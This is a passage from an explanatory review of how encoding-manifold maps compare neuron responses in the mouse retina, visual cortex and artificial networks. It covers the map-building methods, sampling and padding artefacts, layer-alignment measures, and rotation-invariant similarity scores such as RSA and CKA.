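The next step links neighbouring neurons. With t-SNE and UMAP, the user has to decide roughly how many neighbours each neuron has. Iterated adaptive neighbourhoods (IAN), an algorithm that Dyballa and Zucker published in 2023, works this out from the data. It first links two neurons if no third neuron lies inside the sphere that has the two at opposite ends of a diameter. It then gives each neuron $i$ its own width $\sigma_i$, so that closeness falls off faster where neurons are crowded. A common formula for closeness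 of this kind, for neurons a distance $d_{ij}$ apart, is

$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}\right).$$

The algorithm removes links that are too long for these widths, adjusts the widths, and repeats both steps until the links and widths agree.

Finally, diffusion maps turn the closeness values into positions. Imagine a walker who moves from neuron to neuron and is more likely to take a step the closer the two neurons are. Two neurons belong together on the map if walkers starting from them tend to end up in the same places. To calculate this, let $D_i = \sum_j K_{ij}$ and

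$$M_{ij} = \frac{K_{ij}}{\sqrt{D_i D_j}}.$$

An eigenvector of $M$ is a list of numbers, one per neuron, that $M$ merely multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is always 1, and its eigenvector reflects only how strongly each neuron is linked overall. If the next eigenvalues are $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$ with eigenvectors $\psi_1, \psi_2, \dots$, the position of neuron $i$ after $m$ steps is

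$$\left(\mu_1^m\,\psi_1(i),\; \mu_2^m\,\psi_2(i),\; \dots\right).$$

The usual setting is a single step, $m = 1$.

Four neurons in two pairs show the effect. If each neuron has a closeness of 1 to itself and its partner, and of $w$ to both members of the other pair, then $\mu_1 = (1-w)/(1+w)$ and the remaining eigenvalues are 0. Partners therefore share a position, and the two pairs are $\mu_1$ apart. This distance is 0.98 when $w = 0.01$ and 0.33 when $w = 0.5$. Groups with few links between them form compact, separate clusters, which merge as the links increase.

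Diffusion maps don't depend on a random start. But they produce many coordinates, and a picture can show only two or three, so how the map looks depends on which ones the researchers plot.

### A test on a simulated ring

Dyballa and colleagues first tried the procedure on a simulated circuit with a known structure. In the ring model of orientation tuning, neurons excite each other if they prefer similar angles and inhibit each other if they prefer different ones. The preferred angles form a closed loop, because a rotating line returns to its starting angle. The researchers simulated responses to gratings moving in eight directions and gave the procedure only the responses, not the connections. The factorisation produced eight components, and the final map was a ring, with neurons that preferred similar angles side by side.

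This is a fairly easy test, because neurons with evenly spaced, bell-shaped tuning curves form a ring even in a plain PCA. The result shows only that the extra steps preserve a simple structure. In their review of the preprint, *PREreview of Population encoding of stimulus features along the visual hierarchy*, Cubero and an anonymous co-reviewer asked what would happen if the preferred directions were unevenly spaced.

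A ring on the map also doesn't prove that the neurons are connected in a ring. Neurons could have the same tuning because they receive the same input, without exciting each other. Dyballa and colleagues say that neighbours on the map may share inputs, have connections to neurons with similar tuning, or both.

### Retina and visual cortex

For the real recordings, the researchers used six kinds of moving stimulus. Two were gratings, one with wide stripes and one with narrow. The other four were fields of dots, either single dots or short rows of three, and either lighter or darker than the background. Each stimulus moved in eight directions. All six looked roughly the same everywhere on the screen, so a neuron's response should not have depended on which part of the screen it responded to.

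The retinal map contains 1,149 ganglion cells, the cells that send the retina's output to the brain, from three retinas kept alive in a dish. The cells formed clusters with distinct responses and abrupt changes between them. To find out whether the clusters were cell types, the researchers measured which part of the visual field each cell responded to, using a separate stimulus, a flickering checkerboard. Ganglion cells of a single type form a mosaic across the retina, each covering its own patch and overlapping its neighbours only slightly, and the cells in a cluster were arranged this way.

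This is good evidence that the clusters are real, because the map did not use the cells' locations, and an arbitrary group of cells would probably have left some areas bare and covered others several times. The clusters do not match the cell types completely, though. A mouse has about 40 types of ganglion cell, and electrodes pick up some types much more readily than others, so the researchers did not expect one cluster for every type.

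The map of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process most visual information, contains 640 neurons recorded in awake mice that were free to run on a floating ball. The map had no clear gaps between neurons. Along one path across it, the neurons' responses shifted from every stimulus to only wide-stripe gratings moving in a particular direction. Along another, they shifted from every stimulus to a preference for light dots. A clustering algorithm that detects dense regions also showed less clustering in the cortex than in the retina.

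The V1 map does have structure. Probable inhibitory neurons, which the researchers identified by the shape of their electrical signals, gathered in different regions from probable excitatory ones, and neurons from different depths of the cortex also tended to lie in different places, although the procedure had no information about cell type or depth. When the researchers selected the 35 percent of neurons tuned to the orientation of wide-stripe gratings and no longer ignored direction, they recovered a ring like the simulated one.

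Dyballa and colleagues offer two possible reasons for a continuum in V1. Its neurons may be so densely interconnected that they influence one another across any boundary, or V1 may thoroughly mix the separate signals from the retina. The researchers illustrate the first possibility with a simulated network of several groups. When almost all links were within groups, the map split into islands, which joined up as links between groups were added. However, the links represent similar responses, which the researchers warn need not correspond to physical connections.

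### The same stimuli in image classifiers

The researchers then gave the moving patterns to ResNet50, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. It processes one image at a time, so a neuron's time course is its activation for each successive frame. They sampled 2,000 neurons from the fourth of the network's five stages, with more active neurons more likely to be chosen.

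The resulting map was more clustered than the retina's. Most of its clusters corresponded to a single channel each. Individual neurons often had tuning like that of V1 cells, so the difference from V1 was visible only across the whole population. Similar clusters appeared in other stages of ResNet50 and in VGG16.

They also tested two networks that other groups had proposed as models of the mouse's visual system. One was MouseNet, whose structure is based on the anatomy of the mouse brain. The other was a version of AlexNet trained without class labels by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar outputs to altered versions of the same image. Both maps had dense groups, usually from one channel, with sparser regions between them. The researchers judged both maps closer to those of the retina and the other networks than to that of V1.

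Earlier studies had reported that both models matched the population responses of mouse cortex well. The findings are compatible, because two systems can distinguish the same inputs while distributing the computation differently across their neurons, as the digit networks of Bertram and colleagues did.

### The argument about big retinas

The reasoning behind the slogan has four premises:

1. Neurons in the retina form clusters. Each cluster is a cell type, whose members respond alike and cover different parts of the visual field.
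2. Neurons in V1 form a continuum.
3. Neurons in the networks form clusters. Most clusters are channels, whose members respond alike and cover different parts of the image.
4. A network that encodes visual features as V1 does should have a neuron map with the same shape as V1's.

It follows that the networks do not encode visual features as V1 does and are more like the retina, in that the networks and the retina both have many neurons that share response patterns and few with patterns in between. The similarity does not extend to which features the neurons respond to, since ResNet50's fourth stage can detect features far more complicated than anything a retina detects.

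Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the model is for. Someone who wants to predict which images a mouse can tell apart may not care how the responses are divided among neurons, but the shape of the neuron map is directly relevant to a researcher who wants to know what each cell in V1 contributes.

### Fifty copies of one channel

The most serious objection is that the networks' clusters of near-identical neurons follow from the design of the network and the choice of stimuli, provided the sample contains several neurons from each channel. Neurons in a channel share weights, so if the image looks the same everywhere, they receive almost the same input and must give almost the same response. A moving grating reaches different positions at slightly different moments, but smoothing the responses over time reduces that difference.

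Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, acknowledge that grouping by channel is not entirely surprising in layers that share weights. They sampled 40 channels and took 50 neurons from each, a method they attribute to the 2024 study. If the 40 channels had completely unrelated response patterns, sampling one neuron from each would produce a map of 40 scattered points, while sampling 50 from each would produce 40 tight clusters from the same network.

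Sampling matters a lot in ResNet50's fourth stage because its 18 convolutional layers have 9,216 channels in total. If the researchers had drawn 2,000 neurons evenly at random, about four out of five would have been the only neuron from their channel. A map can have many neurons per channel only if the sampling concentrates on a small share of the channels.

The retina also repeats each cell type across its surface, so the comparison is fair. A retinal map with only one ganglion cell of each type would have no clusters either. But engineers build the repetition into convolutional networks before training begins, so an untrained network would probably form clusters by channel as well. In that case, the clusters would be little evidence of what the network has learned.

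A more informative control would use one neuron per channel and as many channels as possible. It could have three results:

- If the channels still formed separate groups, the network would have distinct families of features, and the case for a discrete organisation would be much stronger.
- If the channels formed a continuum, the original clusters would have come from repeated sampling, and the arrangement of the features themselves could be similar to V1's.
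- If the channels were scattered, with no close neighbours, the network would resemble neither the retina nor V1.

The main text of the 2024 article describes no such control. Bertram and colleagues varied how they sampled a foundation model of mouse vision, choosing channels and neurons either at random or by activity, and doubling the number of channels. The clusters remained, but every version had at least 50 neurons per channel, so these tests can't answer the question.

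The 2024 study found that different channels, even in successive layers, had largely uncorrelated activity, and it gives this as the reason for the gaps between clusters. This makes the scattered result more likely. However, a small sample of channels could also leave gaps in a continuum. If 40 points are spread evenly through a five-dimensional space, there are about two along each dimension, while 640 points give between three and four. If the 2024 maps also used 40 channels, they covered the range of possible features much more thinly than the V1 recordings did.

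### Noise and behaviour in the recordings

Noise could make separate groups of V1 neurons look like a continuum. Suppose two equally common types differ by 1 on some measure, and noise shifts each neuron's value by a normally distributed amount. If the standard deviation of the noise is 0.5 or more, the distribution has one peak instead of two.

Differences in noise and behavior could confound the comparison between the three kinds of data. The networks have no noise, and their maps are the most clustered. The retinas were recorded in a dish, isolated from the animal's behavior. The V1 recordings, which gave the continuum, came from animals that could move their eyes, become more or less alert and start to run, all of which can affect visual responses. Cubero raised these concerns and asked whether the maps would survive added noise.

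The researchers showed each V1 stimulus at least 20 times, and averaging over these trials reduces independent noise by a factor of about 4.5. Averaging is less effective at removing variation caused by behaviour that lasts through many trials, such as a long run on the ball. A direct test would be to add noise of the strength found in V1 to the responses of the retina or a network and check whether their clusters disappear.

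The orderly arrangement of cell types and cortical layers is evidence that noise does not dominate the V1 map. The map could still contain real groups with blurred edges, since such groups could also differ in their mix of cell types and layers.

Cubero also suspected that some paths across the V1 map merely ran from neurons that fire a lot to neurons that fire little. In later recordings, firing rate does rise steadily across the map, but other properties vary along different directions, so firing rate can't account for the whole arrangement.

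### Six kinds of stimulus

The stimuli cover only a few properties of an image, such as the width, angle, contrast and movement of its parts, so cells that differ in their response to colour could look the same on these maps. Dyballa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but expect the difference between V1 and the networks to persist with richer stimuli. They point out that the stimuli activated ResNet50 about as strongly as natural images did, and that the network classified these stimuli with confidence.

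The classifications suggest that this reply is weaker than it sounds. ResNet50 labelled the patterns as objects such as window shades, spider webs, mazes and strainers, which are a tiny part of what it can recognise. A neuron that distinguishes dogs from wolves may respond strongly to a grating, but that response can't show how the neuron differs from one that detects car wheels.

Richer stimuli could also break up the networks' clusters. Neurons in one channel can respond differently to photographs despite their shared weights, like the copies of the cat-face neuron in the earlier example. The clusters by channel should persist only if the new stimuli also look much the same at every position. Dyballa and colleagues want to keep this uniformity, and suggest adding colour, changes in brightness, and layers of dots that move at different speeds to imitate depth.

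The timing of the networks' responses may also be too simple. Cubero notes that the ResNet50 neurons in the article's plots seem to lack the brief responses to a new stimulus that are common in the retina and V1. If a network processes each frame separately, its neurons cannot adapt to a stimulus that stays the same. This gives them fewer ways to differ from one another, which could contribute to the gap between the networks and V1 even without weight sharing.

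### From gratings to natural scenes

*Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas* (Dyballa, Field and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the V1 analysis with different stimuli, electrodes and animals. It used public Allen Institute recordings from 32 mice, covering V1 and five higher visual areas. The mice had seen 40 moving gratings, 120 still gratings and 118 natural scenes.

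The researchers built the maps from the gratings alone. A natural scene varies from place to place, so two neurons that cover different parts of the screen effectively receive different images. Putting their responses in the same row of the table would treat them as responses to one stimulus.

V1 again looked continuous, this time with 1,261 neurons, and so did the other five areas. The continuum in the 2024 study is therefore unlikely to have come from its particular stimuli or equipment. These mice were awake too, so the concern about behaviour remains. The researchers say they use "continuous" only as a description, for maps that have no clearly separate clusters and whose properties vary smoothly. They leave a rigorous test to future work and accept that other stimuli might still reveal clusters.

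The choice of view also makes a smooth picture more likely. The V1 data vary in about six dimensions, and the researchers chose the two coordinates in which a property such as orientation selectivity comes closest to a steady slope. In the chosen view of V1, a steady slope accounted for 99 percent of the variance in orientation selectivity. If the property were randomly distributed, the best of a few hundred views would account for only about 1 percent, so the slope is real. But one property can change gradually even if the neurons form separate groups in other dimensions.

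The researchers then coloured each neuron by the logarithm of the ratio between its average responses to natural scenes and to still gratings. Neurons that preferred natural scenes and neurons that preferred gratings lay on opposite sides of the V1 map, although the procedure had not used the natural scenes. The other five areas showed similar gradients.

To explain the pattern, the researchers looked at each neuron's preferred stripe width. Neurons that preferred the widest or narrowest stripes tended to respond more strongly to natural scenes, while those that preferred intermediate widths responded more strongly to gratings, so a graph of the average log ratio against stripe width is U-shaped. The two sets of images had similar overall amounts of coarse and fine detail (correlation 0.90), so a simple difference in content probably doesn't explain the pattern.

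The grating responses could produce this result on their own, because they are the denominator of the ratio and were also used to build the map. A neuron that prefers an extreme width responds to fewer neighbouring widths in the set, which could lower its average response to gratings and raise the ratio. To test this, the researchers exchanged the natural-scene responses among neurons at random, left the grating responses unchanged, and measured how much higher the ratio was at the two extreme widths than at the three intermediate ones. Any effect of the gratings alone would remain after the shuffle. In five of the six areas, the real U was deeper than the shuffled data could plausibly produce, so the natural-scene responses contribute to it.

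A map made with one set of inputs can therefore predict responses to another set, but only in terms of broad preferences. Two neighbours that both prefer natural scenes may respond to entirely different scenes. Dyballa and colleagues acknowledge that directly comparing stripe width with the log ratio could have revealed the U without any map, but they got the idea for that comparison from the map.

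Preferences also varied with cortical depth, but less consistently. When the researchers compared each neuron's strongest response to a natural scene with its strongest response to a grating, neurons in the upper layers of most areas preferred natural scenes. When they compared average responses instead, layers differed mostly in V1.

### Looking for types in the cortex

The cortex can have distinct cell types even if its map of responses is continuous, because neurons also differ in shape, in electrical behaviour and in which genes they use. Dyballa and colleagues think V1 has many distinct types in this sense and conclude that they must serve a different purpose there than in the retina. Cubero's review is more cautious, citing gene studies in which inhibitory neurons fall into clusters while excitatory neurons form a single continuum ordered by layer. If that is right, the continuous map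 may partly reflect the biology of the excitatory cells, which are the majority.

In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) study networks trained to predict how recorded neurons respond to images. Such a network learns an embedding for each neuron, a short list of numbers that describes what the neuron responds to. In good models of mouse V1, these embeddings do not form clear clusters, which could reflect V1 itself or a shortcoming of the models. The researchers therefore added a term to the training objective that pulls each embedding towards one of several centres. Repeated training runs then grouped the neurons more consistently, and the models still predicted the responses well.

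The result shows that the data are compatible with sorting V1 neurons into types. It is weaker evidence that the types exist, because the added term would tighten the groups even if the neurons formed a continuum. Consistent groups don't prove that types exist either, because an algorithm that divides a long, evenly filled strip of points into two groups will usually cut it across the middle every time, even though the strip has no gap there.

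## Comparing the layers of one network

Each map of the retina, the cortex or an image classifier covered one population of neurons. To see how responses change as an input passes through a network, a researcher has to compare several layers. The researcher can either place the neurons of all the layers in one joint map or make a separate map of each layer and compare the maps.

### Joint maps and separate maps

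A joint map is possible because all the layers respond to the same inputs, so every neuron's response profile has the same length. The distance between a neuron in layer 1 and a neuron in layer 3 is then as well defined as the distance between two neurons in layer 1. Comparing neurons by their weights would not work, because neurons in different layers often have different numbers of weights.

Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons on handwritten digits and put all 192 neurons on one map. Neurons from different layers often landed together, which suggests that the layers contain neurons with similar responses. However, the researchers judged this from the map, which kept only 26 percent of each neuron's ten nearest neighbours (random placement would keep about 5 percent). A more direct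 test would use the full profiles to count how many of each neuron's nearest neighbours come from its own layer. If layers made no difference, about a third would.

Separate maps have no common coordinates, so neurons at the top left of two maps are not necessarily related. Readers can compare only the maps' shapes, such as the number of groups, the gaps between them, or whether a property changes gradually across a map.

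Dyballa, Field and colleagues compared separate maps in this way in *Encoding manifolds constructed from grating responses organize responses to natural scenes*, an early version of their study of six visual areas in the mouse. On the V1 map, the preference for natural scenes changed at right angles to orientation selectivity. Because this angle is measured within a single map, it can be compared with the angle between the same two properties on another area's map. The direction in which a single property changes, such as left to right, cannot be compared between maps.

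The maps of two layers can have the same shape even though their neurons respond to different things. Suppose one layer has a group of neurons for cats and a group for night scenes, and the next has groups for dogs and cars. Each layer's own map shows two islands, while a joint map of both layers shows four.

A joint map uses one projection for every layer, so large differences between layers can take up most of the plane and squeeze the structure within each layer into small patches. The projection method can also affect whether points appear connected. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) plotted the neurons of a small recurrent network at many moments in training and many steps of the input. The same points formed one continuous shape with the paper's proposed method and a broken one with t-SNE. A gap between layers on a joint map therefore needs the same checks as a gap between clusters.

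### Aligning separate maps

Procrustes alignment turns one set of points until it lies as close as possible to another. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be tables with one row per point, both centred and scaled to the same overall size. The method looks for the rotation or reflection $R$ that gives the smallest value of

$$\lVert Z_1 - Z_2R\rVert^2,$$

the sum of the squared distances between corresponding rows. A value of 0 means that the two shapes match exactly.

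Row 5 must therefore represent the same thing in both tables. This holds for inputs, because every layer processes the same photographs, and Bertram and colleagues use Procrustes alignment for inputs. It does not hold for neurons in different layers, since the fifth neuron of one layer has no natural partner in the next. A researcher could pair the neurons by some rule and then overlay the maps, but a good fit would only show that the maps have similar shapes, not that overlapping neurons respond alike. For neurons, the method is better suited to comparing two maps of the same layer, such as maps made with different random seeds.

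Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares shapes without fixed partners. Let $C_{ii'}$ be the distance between neurons $i$ and $i'$ on one map, and $D_{jj'}$ the distance between neurons $j$ and $j'$ on the other. The method spreads each neuron's weight over possible partners, with $\pi_{ij}$ as the amount that links $i$ to $j$, and looks for the matching that minimises

$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'}\left(C_{ii'}-D_{jj'}\right)^2\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{i'j'}.$$

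The distance is the square root of this minimum. It works even when one layer has more neurons than the other.

Bertram and colleagues used this distance to compare encoding manifolds. They made 18 maps of the mouse retina and V1, using 10, 15 or 20 components and 50, 75 or 100 percent of the neurons. The distances grouped the retinal maps together and the V1 maps together, so the difference in shape between retina and V1 does not depend on these settings.

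However, a small Gromov–Wasserstein distance does not prove that two maps have the same topology. In a test with simple shapes, the distance between a sphere and a ball was small, although a sphere is hollow and a ball is solid. The researchers also say that nobody has yet checked the measure against known circuit differences between a model and a brain.

### Differences that come from scale and size

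Without normalisation, a joint map can separate layers just because their activations have different sizes. Gigante and colleagues found that most of the variation in the raw activations came from the bias, so they subtracted each neuron's mean and divided by its standard deviation before measuring similarity.

Mapping each layer separately avoids problems caused by differences in scale between layers, but not by those within a layer. If a few neurons in a layer are much more active than the rest and the profiles keep that difference, those neurons can stretch the map in one direction. The layer then looks different from its neighbours even if most of its neurons respond like theirs.

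A difference in size can also make two layers look different on a joint map when their neurons respond in the same ways. Suppose the map contains 1,000 neurons from one layer and 50 from another, with exactly the same mix of responses in each. About 95 percent of the neighbours of a neuron in the large layer come from its own layer, compared with about 5 percent for a neuron in the small one. As a result, the large layer looks self-contained and the small one looks scattered.

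On separate maps, a small layer can look more broken up than a large one. If 2,000 neurons and 50 neurons are each spread evenly over a square of the same size, neighbours in the smaller set are about six times as far apart. Sampling the same number of neurons from each layer removes this difference, but the samples can still cover different fractions of the layers. Fifty neurons are half of a channel with 10 by 10 positions but only 0.5 percent of one with 100 by 100.

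### A model of mouse vision, stage by stage

The most detailed comparison of this kind is of a network that predicts how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to video. Eric Wang and colleagues published the network in 2025 as a foundation model, a large model that others can adapt to new tasks. According to The Transmitter, they trained it on recordings from about 135,000 neurons, and it can predict responses in new mice and to new kinds of stimuli.

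The main part of the model has three modules. An encoder with ten convolutional layers processes the video, and its later layers can draw on up to 12 earlier time steps. A recurrent module then combines the current frame with a memory of earlier ones. A readout module, trained separately for each mouse, samples the recurrent module's channels at particular positions and takes a weighted sum to predict each recorded neuron's activity.

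In January 2026, Bertram and colleagues made separate encoding manifolds for several layers. They used the moving gratings and dots from the earlier work on the retina and V1. There were 11 patterns, each moving in eight directions, which gave 88 sequences of 37 frames. Where a pattern came in a coarse and a fine version, the maps use the version that produced stronger responses, which leaves six patterns. They sampled 40 channels from each layer and 50 neurons from each channel, favouring those with strong responses.

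They also tested how well each layer distinguishes the 11 patterns by comparing the response to each sequence with the three most similar responses. Guessing would be right 9 percent of the time. The last two columns of the table give the average of four scores for how well the layer aligns with recordings from the retina and V1.

| Stage | Neuron map | Patterns identified | Score, retina | Score, V1 |
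|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, layer 1 | Regions by channel, with an unselective arm | 41% | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Encoder, layer 8 | Channels more mixed, with an unselective arm | 61% | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Recurrent | Regions by channel, no unselective arm | 73% | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Readout | Separate clusters, nearly one per channel | 63% | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Output | Continuous | 67% | 0.34 | 0.48 |

In the encoder, neurons from the same channel tended to lie together on the map. One arm instead contained neurons from several channels that stayed highly active throughout every sequence, whatever the pattern or direction. Layer 8 also had an arm of neurons selective for orientation, which the researchers consider compatible with biology. The recurrent module had no unselective arm, and many of its neurons responded most strongly to a particular direction.

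The readout map was the most clustered. Neurons from the same channel responded almost identically, more uniformly than cells of a single type in the retina. As with the image classifiers, the clustering is partly a result of drawing many neurons from each channel. The readout also samples each channel only near the centre of the image, which makes the neurons' responses even more alike.

The output map was smooth, and its shape was the closest to V1's. A smooth output can come from a clustered readout because each output neuron is a weighted sum of many channels. With only two channels, for example, output neurons whose weights shifted gradually from all on one channel to all on the other would form an unbroken line between two clusters. The output also has no channels to produce repeated copies, and training fits each of its neurons to a real neuron in the mouse. A shape like V1's is therefore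 expected if the training succeeded, and it is little evidence of how the earlier stages work.

The responses of individual output neurons did not match V1 as well as the shape did. Too many of these neurons fired briefly and then fell quiet, and this was true across different animals, recordings and sampling methods.

Bertram and colleagues suggest adding recurrence to the early layers and giving the readout fewer, more mixed channels. The maps are a reason to try these changes, but the researchers did not build the altered model, so it is unknown whether the changes would make it more like a brain or better at predicting responses.

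All the layers received the same sequences, so the researchers could have made a joint map. It could have shown whether the readout's clusters respond the same way as particular regions of the recurrent map. With separate maps, the researchers had to compare example responses from each stage.

### Where the maps and the alignment scores disagree

One of the four alignment scores is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which barely changed between the two groups of digit networks. Of the other three, canonical correlation analysis finds combinations of neurons in the two systems that rise and fall together. Linear predictivity measures how well a weighted sum of the model's activity predicts the brain's, and dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) compares how activity changes over time.

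The recurrent module had the highest average score with V1, at 0.53. The researchers say this supports their analysis of how each layer arranges the stimuli, which also placed the recurrent module closest to biology. But the recurrent neuron map was still divided by channel, unlike the continuum in V1, and its neurons had different time courses. The recurrent module also had the highest score with the retina, so a high score does not indicate a similarity specific to V1.

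The average score and the neuron map also disagree for the readout. Its average score with V1 was 0.38, higher than any encoder layer's, but its neuron map was the least like V1's.

The later study by Bertram and colleagues shows that the scores can depend little on how responses are divided among individual neurons. They drew about 100 V1 neurons, either as 50 pairs spread across the map or as ten tight groups. Compared with the full V1 population, the spread-out sample had an RSA score of 0.91 and the grouped sample 0.93. For the mouse model, the grouped sample scored lower than the spread-out one (0.75 versus 0.88), but its scores also varied more from draw to draw.

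DSA produced a different kind of error. It gave the first encoder layer a score of 0.91 with V1, slightly above the recurrent module's 0.88, although the first layer was the worst at distinguishing the patterns. The researchers explain that a repeating stimulus, such as a moving grating, makes the layer's activity loop, which DSA does not distinguish from the richer changes over time in a brain. Without DSA, the average score with V1 falls from 0.53 to 0.42 for the recurrent module and to 0.08 for the first layer. The recurrent module still scores higher, but its average of 0.53 depends heavily on the one score that the researchers found misleading.

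### An arm made of edge neurons

The unselective arm in the encoder came from the edges of the image. A convolutional neuron near an edge has a window that extends beyond the picture, so the network fills in the missing values, usually with zeros. This is called padding, and it creates an artificial border around every image. A neuron whose window contains the border can respond to it no matter what the picture shows.

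An earlier version of the study, *Manifolds and Modules* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2025), found that neurons in the layer 8 arm had high average activity that varied little over time, low orientation selectivity, and no orderly pattern in their preferred stimuli. When the researchers drew neurons only from the central part of each channel, the arm disappeared, along with most of the change over time in the layer's overall activity. They found a similar arm in another group's model of the visual cortex, where it also came from the border regions, so the problem is not limited to this network.

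Padding can affect far more than the outermost neurons. In a 20-by-20 channel with 3-by-3 windows, 76 of the first layer's 400 neurons (19 percent) have windows that reach past the edge. Each further layer of the same kind extends the effect one position inward, so by the fifth layer padding can affect 300 of the 400 neurons.

Bertram and colleagues kept the edge neurons in their main maps because these neurons are part of the network's normal operation. They argue that leaving them out would misrepresent the network's internal dynamics. This is a good reason if the aim is to describe everything the network does, since later layers also receive the edge neurons' activity.

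It is a weaker reason when the aim is to compare the network with a brain. The researchers describe the unselective neurons as a significant departure from biology, because the retina has none and the cortex does not set its less selective neurons apart in this way. The departure is real, but it comes from a convention for handling borders and may have little to do with the visual features the encoder has learned. This explanation is in the main text of the 2025 version and in an appendix of the January 2026 version.

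The edge neurons also complicate the comparison between stages. According to the researchers, the attention layer at the start of the recurrent module can filter out the edge effects. A convolution at the end of the module brings them back, and the readout removes them again by sampling only central positions. The arm therefore disappears between the encoder and the recurrent module partly because the network handles borders differently. Comparing the recurrent map with the central-only map of layer 8 would show more fairly what else changed.

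### Checks on sampling and random seeds

The researchers favoured strongly responding neurons, so their sample may contain more edge neurons than an even sample would. In the sampling tests described earlier, the neurons still clustered by channel.

They report that random sampling made no qualitative difference in general. But the maps they show for these tests are all from the readout, where the edge effects have already disappeared, so these maps cannot show how the size of the unselective arm in the encoder depends on sampling.

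The published map of each layer comes from a single random draw of neurons. The researchers say that preliminary tests with other draws gave consistent structures. They repeated the tensor factorisation 50 times, which guards against a poor factorisation but not against an unusual draw. They also checked their findings on other recording sessions. Drawing more than 2,000 neurons did not change the overall shape much but made clusters harder to separate, so even with this method, the number of neurons affects how clustered a layer looks.

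The factorisation's error was 37 percent in the first encoder layer, 16 percent in the recurrent module and 9 percent at the output. The first layer's map therefore omits more of its neurons' responses, which is another reason for caution when comparing its shape with those of the other layers' maps.

### When a smooth map counts as cortex-like

Encoder layers 2, 4 and 5 also had smooth maps, but Bertram and colleagues did not interpret them as similar to V1. They argue that these layers detect only simple features and that differences in overall activity dominate the maps. Both reasons are plausible, but the researchers do not state a rule for when smoothness is evidence of a cortex-like organisation, and they need one to count it as evidence at the output and not in the encoder.

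A simple example shows why smoothness is not enough. Suppose each neuron in a layer responds equally to all four stimuli, and the neurons differ only in how strongly they respond. Their profiles are multiples of (1, 1, 1, 1), so the map is a smooth line. If we divide each profile by its length, the line shrinks to a point, because the neurons do not differ in what they respond to.

One possible rule is to call a smooth map cortex-like only if it meets three conditions. It must stay smooth after edge neurons and differences in overall activity are removed, several properties must then vary in different directions across it, and the neurons' time courses must resemble those in the cortex. V1 meets at least part of this standard, since orientation selectivity and the preference for natural scenes change in different directions on its map. The model's output has a similar shape, but its time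 courses don't resemble those in the cortex, as the researchers point out.

Layers 2, 4 and 5 might also fail, but the published evidence is not enough to tell. The researchers show a map without edge neurons only for layer 8, and in the 2025 version they plot properties such as orientation selectivity only for layer 8 and the recurrent module. Making the same plots for the early layers, with edge neurons removed and activity normalised, would show whether anything besides strength varies smoothly there.

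## Comparing neurons across networks and over training

Neurons from two networks can share a map, just as neurons from two layers can, because they all respond to the same inputs and their response profiles therefore have the same length.

The neurons' numbers are arbitrary and don't affect their positions on a joint map. Exchanging neurons 5 and 9 of a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks trained from different random weights might both learn a neuron that responds to cats, numbered 5 in one and 212 in the other. The two neurons' response profiles would nearly match, so they would appear together on the map.

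Some networks divide the same input differently. One language model may split "unhappy" into two tokens while another keeps it whole. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) keep only the token boundaries that both models share and average each neuron's activation over the tokens between those boundaries, so each neuron in either model has one value for "unhappy". For image models with different grids of positions, they interpolate the activations onto a common grid.

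### A rotation can hide every match

Two networks can hold the same information without having any neurons in common. Suppose one network has the neurons P and Q, and another has R and S:

| Input | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, night | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Cat, daylight | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Car, night | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Car, daylight | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

In one network, P separates cats from cars and Q separates night from day. In the other, R is $(P+Q)/\sqrt2$ and S is $(Q-P)/\sqrt2$, which rotates the four photographs by 45 degrees around the origin and keeps the distances between them the same. The next layer loses no information, because its weights can undo the rotation. For example, a neuron that computes $3P+Q$ in the first network can get the same value in the second by computing $2.83R-1.41S$.

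But neither P nor Q has a counterpart, because each correlates equally strongly with R and S, at 0.71 or −0.71. In larger layers the correlations can be much weaker. If a rotation spreads each of n uncorrelated, equally variable neurons evenly over n neurons in the other network, every correlation has a size of $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.5 for four neurons and 0.1 for a hundred. The two networks would then look unrelated on a joint map.

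### Scores that ignore rotation

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the problem by comparing inputs. It makes a table of the distances between all pairs of inputs for each network, then measures how well the two tables agree. P and Q produce the same table as R and S, so the networks get a perfect score.

CKA reaches the same result by another route. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two response matrices after subtracting each neuron's mean. The linear version of CKA is

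$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{T}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other. If the second network were an exact copy of the first, P would have a correlation of 1 with one neuron and 0 with the other, and the squares would add up to 1. With R and S, both correlations have a size of 0.71, and the squares again add up to 1. CKA is therefore 1 in both cases.

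The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) calls CKA one of the most widely used scores for comparing networks. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that linear CKA is equivalent to a form of RSA under certain conditions. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that researchers usually ignore rotation because, when comparing whole populations, they often care more about how the inputs are arranged than about single neurons.

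The score also depends on the inputs. In *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, Li and Scheidegger (2021) found that the CKA between layers of an image classifier changed with the class of photographs they used.

### Soft matching

A score that is sensitive to rotation has to pair up neurons. Soft matching, from *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), does this even when the networks have different numbers of neurons. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, define the score as

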